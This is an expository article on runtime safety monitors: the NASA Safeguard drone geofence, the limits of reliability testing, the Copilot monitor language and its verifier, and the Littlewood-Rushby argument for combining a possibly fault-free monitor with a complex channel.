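# Runtime monitors as a safety mechanism: what they must check and why they are easier to assure than the systems they watch

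## What a runtime monitor is and why testing alone is not enough

A runtime monitor is a small component that watches a larger system as it runs and raises an alarm when a stated property of that system fails or is about to fail. The alarm triggers a response, such as a warning to an operator, a shutdown or a switch to a backup. The larger system, which does the useful work, is called the operational system. Some authors call the monitor a "guard" or "checker".

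Airplanes have carried simple monitors since at least the 1990s. Interest in monitors has grown since designers began using learned components, such as neural networks, to control vehicles. Nobody can work out from a trained network's weights what it will do in every circumstance, so the usual way of showing that a critical component is safe does not apply to it. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) suggests placing conventionally engineered monitors next to the network where feasible, so that the safety argument assumes as little as possible about the network.

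### A drone in a permitted airspace

One of their examples is an unmanned aircraft flown by AI software. The aircraft counts as safe as long as it stays inside a specified block of airspace. NASA has built a monitor called Safeguard for almost exactly this job. *SAFEGUARD* (Dill, Young and Hayhurst, 2016) sets out the design, and a follow-up paper of the same title by Young, Dill and colleagues reports on its development and flight tests.

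Before take-off, the operator loads the corners of the permitted area, a closed polygon, and a few numbers that describe how the drone moves. From then on, the monitor repeats one short cycle.

Safeguard first determines the drone's position using its own satellite and inertial navigation, independently of the autopilot. The prototype added a network of ground-based radio transmitters because obstructions and jamming can disrupt satellite signals.

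Next it evaluates a predicate, a condition that is either true or false of the current state. Here the condition is that the drone is inside the polygon and farther from the nearest edge than a buffer distance ε. Safeguard detects violations in two ways. Ray casting extends a straight line outward from the drone and counts the polygon edges it crosses; an odd count means the drone is inside. The other method computes the winding number, the number of times the boundary wraps around the drone's position, which is zero if the drone is outside. The buffer ε is the farthest the drone could travel after flight termination. The monitor continually recalculates it from the drone's velocity, attitude and aerodynamics.

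If the predicate is false, the monitor raises the alarm. Safeguard has two output lines, one for a warning and one for the final alarm, and it sets each to "compliant" or "violation" with every position update. The warning line changes to "violation" at ρε from the edge, where ρ is a number greater than 1 that the operator chooses, while the autopilot can still turn the drone around. If the drone could travel 40 metres after losing power (ε = 40 metres) and ρ is 1.5, the warning comes 60 metres from the edge and the final alarm at 40.

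When the monitor raises an alarm in Bloomfield and Rushby's version, a conventional guidance system overrides the AI and keeps the aircraft inside the boundary. Safeguard sends its final alarm to a separate mechanism, which may cut the motors or release a parachute. Dill and colleagues can accept such a blunt response because losing an unmanned aircraft is not in itself a catastrophe, provided it comes down where it can't hurt anyone.

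Both output lines start in the "violation" state and change only when the monitor has sufficient proof of compliance, so a drone with a badly initialised monitor cannot take off. Safeguard's guarantee is narrow. It does not cover whether the drone completes its mission, so a drone that only hovers over its launch pad satisfies the predicate. In return, nothing in the monitor's cycle depends on how the autopilot chose its course, or on whether a person or a neural network wrote the autopilot's rules.

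### What can go wrong, and what a monitor can check

Dependability engineers distinguish faults, errors and failures, using a vocabulary that draws heavily on *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A fault is a cause, such as a design mistake or a broken part. It can produce an error, which is an incorrect value in the system's internal state. An error can lead to a failure, which is a departure from the system's specified or expected behaviour. If a programmer reverses the sign of a wind correction, the reversed sign is the fault, the wrong heading in the drone's memory is the error, and the flight across the boundary is the failure. The terms depend on which level of the system is being described, so a failure of the navigation unit is a fault from the standpoint of the whole drone. A monitor is one way to catch an error before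 it becomes a failure.

Runtime monitoring cannot check every requirement. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as the drone leaving its area, and a finite recording of one flight can show a violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the drone returning to base. No finite recording can refute it, since the drone might still come back. In *Runtime Certification*, Rushby (2008) cites earlier analyses showing that monitoring can ensure only safety properties. Adding a deadline makes this restriction less limiting, because it turns a liveness property into a safety property. If the drone must return within thirty minutes, a monitor can detect a violation once that time has passed. Rushby gives the example of fuel pumps that must activate at least once per hour.

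The monitor itself can go wrong too. In a missed alarm it stays silent although the operational system has become unsafe. In a false alarm it triggers a response when none was needed, and the drone falls out of the sky for nothing. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call these Type 1 and Type 2 failures, or failures of omission and commission. (Statisticians usually number them the other way round, with the false positive as type I.)

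To explain why a system should be believed safe, developers write an assurance case, an organised body of claims, evidence and argument. It is usually called a safety case when the claim concerns safety. According to Rushby, the practice began in Britain after inquiries into disasters in the petrochemical industry. Older certification schemes prescribe the evidence and leave the claims and the argument largely implicit. An assurance case opens all three to inspection, and its top-level claim is about the whole system.

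For the drone, the top-level claim might be that it leaves its area no more than once in a million flight hours. Supporting that claim would need evidence that, at least, the polygon describes the right airspace, the position readings are accurate, the code evaluates the predicate correctly, and the override works in time to keep the drone inside. Only the claim about the predicate concerns the monitor's own logic.

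### Protection systems and monitored architectures

Engineers combine a simple channel with a complex one in two rather different ways, and Littlewood and Rushby treat them separately.

Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, has two protection systems. The primary one is software of about 100,000 lines. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was entirely correct, so it was required to fail no more than once in a thousand demands, where a demand is an occasion when the reactor needs to shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. Either system can shut the reactor down by itself, so engineers call the pair a one-out-of-two system. The pair misses a demand only if both systems miss it, but either system can also shut the reactor down when there is no need.

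In a monitored architecture, the operational channel performs the system's function, and the monitor can only raise an alarm that makes other systems ignore the channel's output. Only the monitor can cause a false alarm. A correct alarm turns a malfunction into a loss of function, which may still be dangerous, so the larger system has to make up for the loss, for example with a second computer or a pilot. Because the operational channel works continuously, it is natural to count failures per hour rather than per demand, and the formulas for the combined failure rate change accordingly.

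The one-out-of-two arrangement suits a plant that has a safe state, such as a reactor that can be shut down. Monitored architectures are an attempt to bring some of the same benefit to systems that must keep running, such as an airliner at cruising altitude. The drone is a monitored system, but its response of cutting the motors is close to a reactor shutdown.

### Why testing runs out

Testing can establish modest claims about a system's reliability, but the strongest claims are far beyond what it can establish. Littlewood and Rushby consider testing feasible for claims down to about one failure in ten thousand demands, provided that the test cases occur with the same probabilities as in real operation and that the testers can reliably tell a right output from a wrong one.

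The best known of these claims comes from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires that any catastrophic failure condition in a large airplane be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to occur in the entire operational life of all airplanes of the type. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) puts this on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour, a figure it traces to the Concorde programme of the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. This gave a ceiling of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Checking the sum over every hazard was impractical, so the regulators assumed that there were at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

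Littlewood and Rushby cite another derivation, based on the total flying hours of a fleet. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about ten million hours. If there are a hundred potentially catastrophic conditions, and none is to occur in that time, each must again have a probability of no more than about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

So the figure is a budget for a single failure condition, and it is based on round-number guesses. Fleets have also grown. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that a modern aircraft type makes 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each over its life. If a hundred failure conditions were all exactly at their limit, that would mean between 15 and 150 catastrophes. The FAA keeps the number because the safety achieved in service has been acceptable. It adds that the number is not a target for the accident rate, and that it supplements the older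 principle that no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe.

Suppose a developer wants to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour by testing alone. If a system has run for *n* hours without failure, and the tester knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failing is only about one half. To derive this, let λ be the unknown failure rate, and treat all its values as equally likely before testing. After *n* failure-free hours, the probability density of λ is *n*e^(−λ*n*). The chance of surviving *m* further hours, averaged over that density, is *n*/(*n* + *m*), which equals one half when *m* = *n*.

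A claim about a billion hours therefore needs about a billion failure-free hours of testing, or roughly 115,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take over a century. That much testing yields only even odds, and ruling out any higher failure rate with 95 per cent confidence takes about three billion hours.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli examined the obvious shortcuts, one of which is to find bugs, fix them and extrapolate the improvement. They fitted a trend to an experimental program whose chance of failing on a given input had dropped from 0.98 after the first repair to below 0.001 after the sixth. Their target was a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure over a ten-hour mission, ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. On the fitted trend, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the target, and finding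 the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Running the tests faster than real time helps in some cases. For a system that receives one input a day, Butler and Finelli calculate that testing would take a practical 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. But a digital flight control system handles ten or more inputs per second, and the developer cannot change that rate.

Regulators nonetheless certify airliners, and the safety record supports their decisions. The limit on testing applies to a tester who "knows nothing else", but developers of critical systems also examine the design and its construction for faults. If they are 95 per cent confident that there are none, Bloomfield and Rushby explain, then *n* failure-free hours support a prediction for about 10*n* more. A new airplane type might need confidence for 100,000 hours in its first year, which would take about 10,000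 hours of testing. Each year without failures then supports confidence in the next. Similarly, where a system is too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts disciplined development, with a rigour that depends on how severe a failure would be.

All of this depends on people understanding how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that nobody understands most learned components well enough. Without that understanding, the developer lacks the prior confidence and again needs 115,000 years of testing. But a program that compares a position with a polygon is simple enough for a few people to examine completely.

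Monitors are easier to assure than the systems they watch, but engineers disagree about how much this helps assure the system as a whole. Some think a simple monitor with verified code can support a strong safety claim. Others think the code is seldom the weak point and that the choice of which property to check matters more. Still others think simple monitors detect too little of what can go wrong, so developers will have to establish trust in the learned components anyway. They disagree about whether a monitor can act in time and whether its guarantee holds regardless of what the monitored system does.

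## The case that a simple monitor can be shown to be free of faults

Littlewood and Rushby think engineers can reasonably claim that a sufficiently simple component contains no fault that could ever make it fail critically, a claim nobody would make for a large program. They call such a component "perfect". Perfection is a weaker requirement than correctness, which is judged against all the written requirements, because a perfect component may violate minor requirements as long as it never causes a critical failure. Assessors can't be certain that a component is perfect, so Littlewood and Rushby assign a probability to it.

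Littlewood and Rushby got the idea from Sizewell B, where one of them worked on the assessment in the early 1990s. The primary protection system's software is so long largely because it also tests its own hardware and manages its redundant parts, so that the plant can keep running when something breaks. The hard-wired secondary system does far less, and they suggest that its assessors might have been able to claim that it had no design faults. Such a claim would not cover physical failures such as broken wires, but engineers understand these better than design faults and expect them to contribute less to the risk of system failure.

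A monitor is meant to have the same advantage as the secondary system. Rushby, the computer scientist Lui Sha and researchers in runtime verification (the field that builds monitors from formal specifications) give several reasons to expect that it will.

### Why checking is easier than doing

A monitor checks a few safety properties and doesn't perform the system's functions. Natarajan Shankar and John Rushby, in a poster for SRI (2009), argue that safety goals are simpler than functional requirements, which makes safety monitors simple enough to verify. For example, an autopilot has to plan a route, hold it in gusts and land, while Safeguard, the drone monitor, only has to compare a position with a polygon.

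Sha devised Simplex, in which a monitor switches control from a complex controller to a simple one. Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) illustrates the idea with sorting. A fast sorting program can be complicated, but checking that a list is in order only requires comparing each item with the next. That check alone would accept a program that overwrote every item with the same number, so Sha makes the fast program rearrange the list through a small verified routine that can move items but not change them. The check and the routine together are still much simpler than the sorting program.

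A monitor also checks only the system's current run. Goodloe, Scott and Perez, in *An Assured Open-Source Framework for Runtime Verification*, contrast this with formal verification, which proves a property for every possible run. To prove in advance that the drone never leaves its area, its developers would need a mathematical model of every mission, gust and sensor fault that the autopilot might meet. Safeguard evaluates its predicate for one position at a time, and that position already reflects the effect of the real wind. The developers still want a proof that covers every run of the monitor, but a monitor is far easier to model than an aircraft in bad weather. The drawback is that nobody learns of a violation until the drone is in the air and about to leave its area.

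The form of a monitor's code can also make it easier to verify. To prove something about a loop, a person or a tool has to find a statement that stays true on every pass, which can take ingenuity. A monitor that stores a fixed number of past values can often do without loops. It runs the same short list of operations at every step, and a tool can translate the whole step into logical formulas. Goodloe adds in *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification* (2016) that monitor code is generally small and comes with a formal specification, which most software lacks.

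Engineers can use a tool to generate a monitor's code from a formal specification instead of writing it by hand. A second tool can then prove that the code matches the specification, as is done with NASA's Copilot.

### Copilot, from specification to proof

NASA began funding Copilot (unrelated to Microsoft's assistant) in 2008, and the firm Galois and the National Institute of Aerospace developed it. It consists of a language for specifying monitors and a compiler that turns the specifications into C. A specification is made up of streams, which are sequences with one value per time step. Some streams carry data from outside, such as sensor readings, and the engineer defines others in terms of them. Whenever a chosen true-or-false stream is true, the monitor calls a function in the surrounding software, for example to raise an alarm.

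*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) explains the method with a thermostat. Its sensor delivers a whole number *x* from 0 to 255, which represents a temperature between −50 and 100 °C. The specification converts the number with the formula 150*x*/255 − 50 and averages five temperatures to smooth out noise. It calls a "heat on" function when the average is below 18 °C and a "heat off" function when it is above 21 °C. The temperature stream begins with five copies of 19.5 so that there are five values to average from the start.

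The compiler turns this stream into a buffer, an array of five numbers with an index that marks the oldest. A C function runs once per time step. It averages the five numbers and calls "heat on" or "heat off" if the condition holds. Then it overwrites the oldest number with the new temperature and moves the index to the next place, going back to the beginning after the fifth. It never needs room for a sixth number, however long the thermostat runs. If the first two readings are 150 and 95, or about 38.2 and 5.9 °C, the first three steps go like this:

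| Step | Average of the five stored values | Function called | Temperature stored at the end of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.5 °C | none | 38.2 °C |
| 2 | 23.2 °C | heat off | 5.9 °C |
| 3 | 20.5 °C | none | the third reading |

Anyone who reads C can convince themselves that this program does what the specification requires. Most real monitors are much longer, and Scott and colleagues wanted evidence that would eventually satisfy an auditor. Their tool, CopilotVerifier, runs alongside the compiler and tries to prove that, for any readings, the specification and the C code call the same functions with the same arguments at every step. It also shows that the code cannot crash or, in another mode, that it crashes only on inputs for which the specification is also undefined.

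The proof works by induction. Let *s*(*n*) be the value of the temperature stream at position *n*, counting from zero, let *b* be the buffer and let *k* be its index. The two programs correspond after *n* steps if

*s*(*n* + *i*) = *b*[(*k* + *i*) mod 5] for *i* = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

CopilotVerifier first shows that the two programs correspond at the start, which only requires comparing five copies of 19.5 in one with five copies in the other. It then assumes that they correspond at an arbitrary point, with symbols in place of the numbers, and shows that they still correspond after each takes one step. Because the symbols can stand for any temperatures, the result covers every sequence of readings, of any length. Computer scientists call this step-by-step correspondence a bisimulation.

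CopilotVerifier breaks the proof into small goals and passes them to a solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. The thermostat needs five goals for the start and 44 for the step. Of those 44, ten concern the equality of stored values, thirty require that the C code never reach outside the buffer, and four concern whether the code calls "heat on" and "heat off" at the right times and with the right arguments. Because the C function has no loops, a single pass through it yields formulas of limited size, which the solver can usually handle without human help.

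Scott and colleagues finished the project in just under a year, while CompCert, a C compiler with a full proof of correctness, and similar projects took several people several years. The work went faster partly because CopilotVerifier checks each program that Copilot's compiler produces, rather than proving the compiler correct in general. A compiler bug therefore turns up as a failed proof for the monitor it affects. The tool has only 1,854 lines of code, plus 871 lines added to an existing Copilot library, because it builds on existing general-purpose verification software.

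The developers tried it on Copilot's own test examples and found a number of bugs in the compiler, of which they cite eight. Two involved unsafe use of memory, four produced incorrect C code, and two gave the C code a different meaning from the specification. One of the last two involved signum, a function that returns the sign of a number as −1, 0 or 1. For an input of zero, the specification gave 0 but the C code returned 1. A monitor that used signum to tell whether a vehicle was moving would have treated a parked vehicle as moving forward.

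The developers have fixed all eight. Copilot's monitors were already small and loop-free, a compiler generated them from formal specifications, and the project ran randomised tests. Some of the memory bugs had still gone unnoticed, and Scott and colleagues think randomised tests would have been unlikely to catch them. The monitors' simplicity had not prevented the faults, but it had kept the proof effort small enough for a one-year project to find them.

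### Monitors for aircraft

The thermostat is a teaching example. For a more realistic test, Scott and colleagues wrote a monitor that warns an unmanned aircraft when it is no longer "well clear" of another one. Let **s** be the horizontal position of one aircraft relative to the other, and **v** their relative horizontal velocity. The time until they are closest is

*t* = −(**s** · **v**) / (**v** · **v**).

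If the other aircraft is 1,000 metres ahead and the gap is closing at 50 metres per second, *t* is 20 seconds. The monitor detects a horizontal violation if the aircraft are already within a threshold distance, or if they will pass within that distance and *t* is below a time limit. It applies a similar test to altitude, and raises the alarm only if it detects both a horizontal and a vertical violation.

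This monitor stores no past values, so the specification and the code trivially agree at the start. The only substantial goal left was to prove that the code raises the alarm exactly when the specification requires it. The formula was large, but the solver proved it in under a second.

A team at NASA's Langley Research Center has flown verified Copilot monitors on drones. The monitors checked for dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal, and raised an alert before the change happened. To justify the flights, the team combined the proof from CopilotVerifier with randomised tests and memory measurements. Even for programs this small, the team used tests and measurements to support its claims that the monitors used limited time and memory and would not crash.

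Reaching that point also took a long time. Goodloe and colleagues recall that Copilot spent its early years as a research project with many student contributors. It flew on test aircraft, but the team never argued to flight safety officials that its monitors reduced an identified hazard. When NASA engineers asked for monitors that could protect flights from unsafe actions, the monitors became critical flight software, subject to review. The team rewrote most of the framework and adopted NASA's prescribed development process, with its plans, coding standards and documented requirements.

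### What the proof leaves out

CopilotVerifier's proof depends on three things being correct. The first is Clang, a widely used compiler that translates the C code into an intermediate form for the verifier to analyse. The second is Crucible, a separate library that defines what that form means. Both have had extensive testing, and Copilot's output uses only a well-understood part of C. The third, the verifier's own account of what a Copilot specification means, is probably the weakest. It has had less scrutiny, and Scott and colleagues say they have no robust way to test it beyond careful engineering and comparison with Copilot's interpreter.

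The verifier also analyses the code with compiler optimisation switched off. Engineers who compile the monitor for the aircraft with optimisation on, or with a different compiler, are relying on that compiler to preserve the program's behaviour.

The proof also doesn't rule out rounding errors in arithmetic with fractions. By default, the solver treats each floating-point operation as a black box. It establishes that the specification and the code apply the same operations to the same values in the same order, without computing the results. If the well-clear formula rounded a number badly, the same error would occur in both versions, and the proof would still succeed.

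Finally, some assumptions concern the software around the monitor. For instance, the alarm function must not overwrite the monitor's memory. Another example is a monitor that adds 1 to a reading, because the result overflows if the reading is already the largest number the computer can store. The engineer can tell the verifier to assume that the reading is never that large, but then the rest of the system has to make sure of it.

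These gaps are small compared with what remains unknown about a neural network, and most would affect a proof about any C program. Engineers can close some of them. For example, compiling with CompCert would remove the need to trust Clang, and the Copilot team plans to revisit this option now that CompCert supports more types of processor.

### Correct code for the wrong check

Scott and colleagues distinguish verifying a monitor from validating it. Verifying it means showing that its code matches its specification, which CopilotVerifier does. Validating it means showing that the monitor enforces what its designers intended.

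The thermostat is a small example of the difference. The reading of 38.2 °C arrives in step 1, but the average doesn't rise until step 2, because the program calculates the average before it stores the new reading. The specification has the same delay, so the proof that the code matches it still succeeds. The delay hardly matters in a living room, but if a collision monitor ran once a second, somebody would have to decide, without help from the proof, whether a one-second delay was too long.

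Formal tools can help with part of validation. Goodloe describes a Copilot monitor for keeping two aircraft apart, typically by at least five nautical miles. It uses a formula, developed by colleagues at NASA, that identifies safe avoidance manoeuvres. To check their specification of the formula, the researchers proved simple theorems that any correct version should satisfy. One is that the verdict stays the same when the calculation is done from the other aircraft's point of view, with relative position **s** and velocity **v** replaced by −**s** and −**v**. A misplaced minus sign in the specification could easily make such a theorem false. The theorems don't establish that five nautical miles is enough separation.

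A second verified monitor has the same limitation. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) presents a monitor for robots that work alongside people. The monitor is written in Lean 4, which is both a programming language and a proof checker, so the theorems are about the same definitions that run. There is no separate C program to compare with a specification, but Lean's compiler still has to be correct.

The monitor measures the distance between person and robot, the robot's speed and the force of any contact, and it also receives an emergency signal. It uses these inputs to classify the risk as safe, warning, danger or emergency, then lets the robot continue, slows it down, makes a protective stop or makes an emergency stop. Rashid proved that the monitor always chooses the mildest response that the safety policy permits for the assessed risk. The robot continues at normal speed only when the assessed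 risk is "safe". Rashid also ran seven scenarios, and the monitor gave the expected response in each, including one where excessive contact force led to a protective stop even though the measured distance was safe.

The theorems are true almost by construction, because the monitor assigns one fixed response to each of the four risk levels. Advocates of simple monitors want them to be this easy to prove things about. But the theorems hold for every choice of thresholds, including one that sets both distance limits to zero. They also concern only the assessed risk, which could be "safe" for a person right next to the robot if the distance sensor were faulty. Rashid leaves it to whoever installs the monitor to validate the thresholds, and has not yet connected the monitor to a physical robot or live sensors.

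### Checks that programmers write by hand

*The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection* (Nancy Leveson, Stephen Cha, John Knight and Timothy Shimeall, 1990) describes an experiment that casts doubt on the idea that short checks are easy to get right. The researchers asked 24 programmers to add checks to existing programs that solved an aerospace problem. Each programmer first designed checks from the requirements alone, then added checks to the code of one program. The researchers ran the modified programs and compared the checks with voting, in which several independently written programs solve the same problem and a disagreement reveals an error.

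The checks exposed faults that voting among 28 versions had missed on a million random inputs, apparently because the checks could examine intermediate values in a calculation, while voting compares only the final answers.

But the programmers varied greatly in their ability to write effective checks. Some checks failed to detect an error only because they were in the wrong place, and many reported errors that did not exist. Adding the checks also introduced new faults into the programs.

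Some of this would not apply to a Copilot monitor. The programmers in the experiment wrote their checks by hand inside the program they were checking, so a mistake in a check could damage the program. Copilot's monitors run as separate tasks that read the system's data at intervals, and CopilotVerifier would expose many coding mistakes. But it would not have caught a check that correctly implemented a bad specification, and many of the false alarms may have come from such checks.

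The experiment also found that checks designed from the requirements alone were generally less effective than a combination of those and checks based on the code. This weakens the case for external monitors, whose checks are usually closer to the first kind because part of a monitor's appeal is its independence from the operational system. An external monitor may have no access to the intermediate values that made the self-checks useful.

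### If proof becomes cheap

The argument so far assumes that proof takes so much work that developers can do it only for something small. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, notes that verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is 23 lines of proof, and about half a day's work, for every line of code. At that rate, verifying the 100,000 lines of code at Sizewell B would have been impractical.

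Kleppmann predicted that language models would soon write such proofs and change the economics completely. Galois, which helped develop CopilotVerifier, makes a similar argument in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, reasoning that AI can automate the hardest and slowest parts of verification.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, has already proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the proofs' length as 180 million lines. They are stronger than CopilotVerifier's proofs in one way, because they apply to the compiled machine code and so don't depend on a C compiler. An ordinary software library can now have this guarantee, which a NASA drone monitor lacked. If proofs are this easy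 to produce, developers might as well verify the operational system and leave out the monitor.

One reply is that a proof needs a specification, and learned components usually don't have one. The Anthropic project largely avoided this problem by choosing a property that every program should have. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs establish that test programs for the libraries exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. They assume a simplified model of the processor and operating system. Thirty of the thermostat's 44 goals are similar, since they are about staying inside the buffer.

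Proving that a program does its job takes more, but it can be done where someone has defined that job. The data format of zlib, a compression library, has a published standard, but nobody has written a comparable one for recognising a pedestrian. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report from OpenNET, describes a further proof that the Linux kernel's version of zlib conforms to the standard for that format.

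This reply is incomplete, because a monitor also needs a specification. Goodloe asks what "do not hit a pedestrian" means precisely, and whether a rule such as keeping five metres from any object in the vehicle's path is what the expert wanted. A monitor cannot check a property that nobody can define. If the property can be defined, as with the drone's polygon, it could equally well serve as the goal of a proof about the autopilot.

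The proof about the autopilot is much harder because it must cover every run. The monitor needs only the property and a current position, while the proof needs the property, an argument that follows the network's calculations through all its weights, and a description of everything the drone might encounter. AI may eventually make the argument about the weights feasible, but a proof checker cannot test the description against the world, for example by checking whether real gusts behave like the ones in the model.

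Littlewood and Rushby recommend having a monitor because the operational system's safety case may be unsound. A sound safety case should already show that the system satisfies the monitored properties, which would make the monitor redundant. For example, a proof about the autopilot might assume that the wind never exceeds 60 kilometres per hour. On a windier day the proof no longer applies, but Safeguard still measures the drone's distance from the boundary.

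This protection covers only some kinds of mistake. If the safety case contains the wrong polygon and the monitor's designers copy it, the monitor will guard the wrong airspace. The monitor helps when developers have reasoned incorrectly from the right property to the design, or have relied on a false assumption that the monitor doesn't share. Even Safeguard makes assumptions about flight when it calculates its buffer.

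Making proofs easy to produce removes much of the monitor's advantage over conventional software with a clear specification, but less of its advantage over learned components. It also makes the length of a specification matter more. A small, verified proof checker will reject any invalid proof, which is why Kleppmann is not worried about language models that write nonsense, but a valid proof can still prove the wrong thing. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files for OpenAI's AI-written mathematics papers did not state the theorem that the paper claimed.

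Kleppmann expects writing the right specification to become the hard part, and someone will still have to read what the machines have proved. An engineer can read the thermostat's specification in a few minutes and spot the one-step delay. A full specification of an autopilot, with its assumptions about wind, sensors and other traffic, would be much longer and would make an error of the same size much easier to miss.

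## How a probably fault-free monitor lowers the system's failure rate

A proof can make it likely that a monitor has no faults, but a top-level claim is about how often the whole system fails. Assessors therefore need a rule for combining what they know about the monitor with what they know about the operational system. Multiplying the two failure probabilities is wrong for most pairs of programs, but Littlewood and Rushby found a form of this rule that holds when one program may have no faults.

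A one-out-of-two system, such as the pair at Sizewell B, misses a demand only if both channels miss it. Suppose each channel fails on one demand in a thousand. If the failures were independent, meaning that one channel's failure did not change the chance of the other's, both would fail on one demand in a million. For software, this calculation assumes that separately written programs fail independently.

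### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program, for a simplified anti-missile system, read up to 100 radar echoes and checked fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether a set of echoes fits inside a circle of a given radius. It then determined whether to launch an interceptor.

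Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Every student got a different set, so that the tests would not filter the same faults out of all the programs. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced only about 127 inputs on which two or more programs failed. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, and Knight and Leveson needed only 2.33 to reject independence with 99 per cent confidence.

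A shared teacher cannot explain this, because the common faults that Knight and Leveson examined all turned up at both universities. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others for everybody, or that debugging removes the isolated mistakes and leaves the common ones. They did not blame the specification.

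Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analyzed such faults and concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to prevent them. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers, using 23 models and three programming languages. These larger differences did not prevent the faults either. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs out of a million, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many contained the same geometric mistake of using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. In 81 pairs written in different languages, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

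Having several programs still helped. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that in Knight and Leveson's data, groups of three programs that voted on the answer were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, though some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs. In the 2026 experiment, voting in threes cut the average from 387 failures per million inputs to 131. More than two thirds of the groups never failed. The rest averaged about 416 failures each and none had more than 419, so voting apparently removed most isolated failures but left one block of shared failures almost intact.

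An assessor can't tell from such averages how much the second program adds in a particular pair. A larger experiment couldn't settle the matter for the most critical systems either. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the very low failure rates those systems require.

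### How difficult demands link the failures

The usual explanation is that demands differ in difficulty. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a program written by a certain method fails on demand *x*. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee built a model on this idea in 1985, and Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to two programs written by different methods, A and B. Each method has its own difficulty function, θA or θB. For a randomly chosen demand,

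P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θA, θB).

The last term is the covariance of the two difficulties. It is positive if demands that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other.

Suppose that one demand in a hundred is hard, and that each program fails on a hard demand with probability 0.1 and never fails on an easy one. Each program then fails on one demand in a thousand overall. Both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in ten thousand, which is a hundred times the result of multiplying 10⁻³ by 10⁻³. The covariance accounts for 99% of this probability. The programs still fail independently on any given demand, but if A has failed, the demand must be hard, so the probability that B fails on it rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

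If each method had trouble with a different one per cent of the demands, the covariance would be negative and the programs would never fail together. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation from Knight and Leveson's programs and a negative one from another experiment. Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case rather contrived and see no way to justify a negative value for a real system. Estimating the covariance directly would require many separately written versions of the same program, which no real project has.

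### A bound without the covariance

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by using a different kind of probability for each channel. pA is the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and pB is the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect, meaning that it has a critical fault.

For any demand there are four combinations, because A fails or succeeds and B is perfect or imperfect. The system can fail in only one of them. If A succeeds, A handles the demand, and if B is perfect, B does. So, with a vertical bar for "given that",

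P(system fails) = P(system fails | A fails and B is imperfect) × P(A fails and B is imperfect).

An imperfect B has a fault somewhere but might well handle this particular demand. Littlewood and Rushby give it no credit for that. They assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does, which sets the first factor to its maximum of 1:

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).

By the definition of conditional probability, the right-hand side equals

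P(A fails | B is imperfect) × pB.

The last step replaces the remaining conditional probability with pA, because B's imperfection gives no information about whether A will fail on this demand. The result is

P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB.

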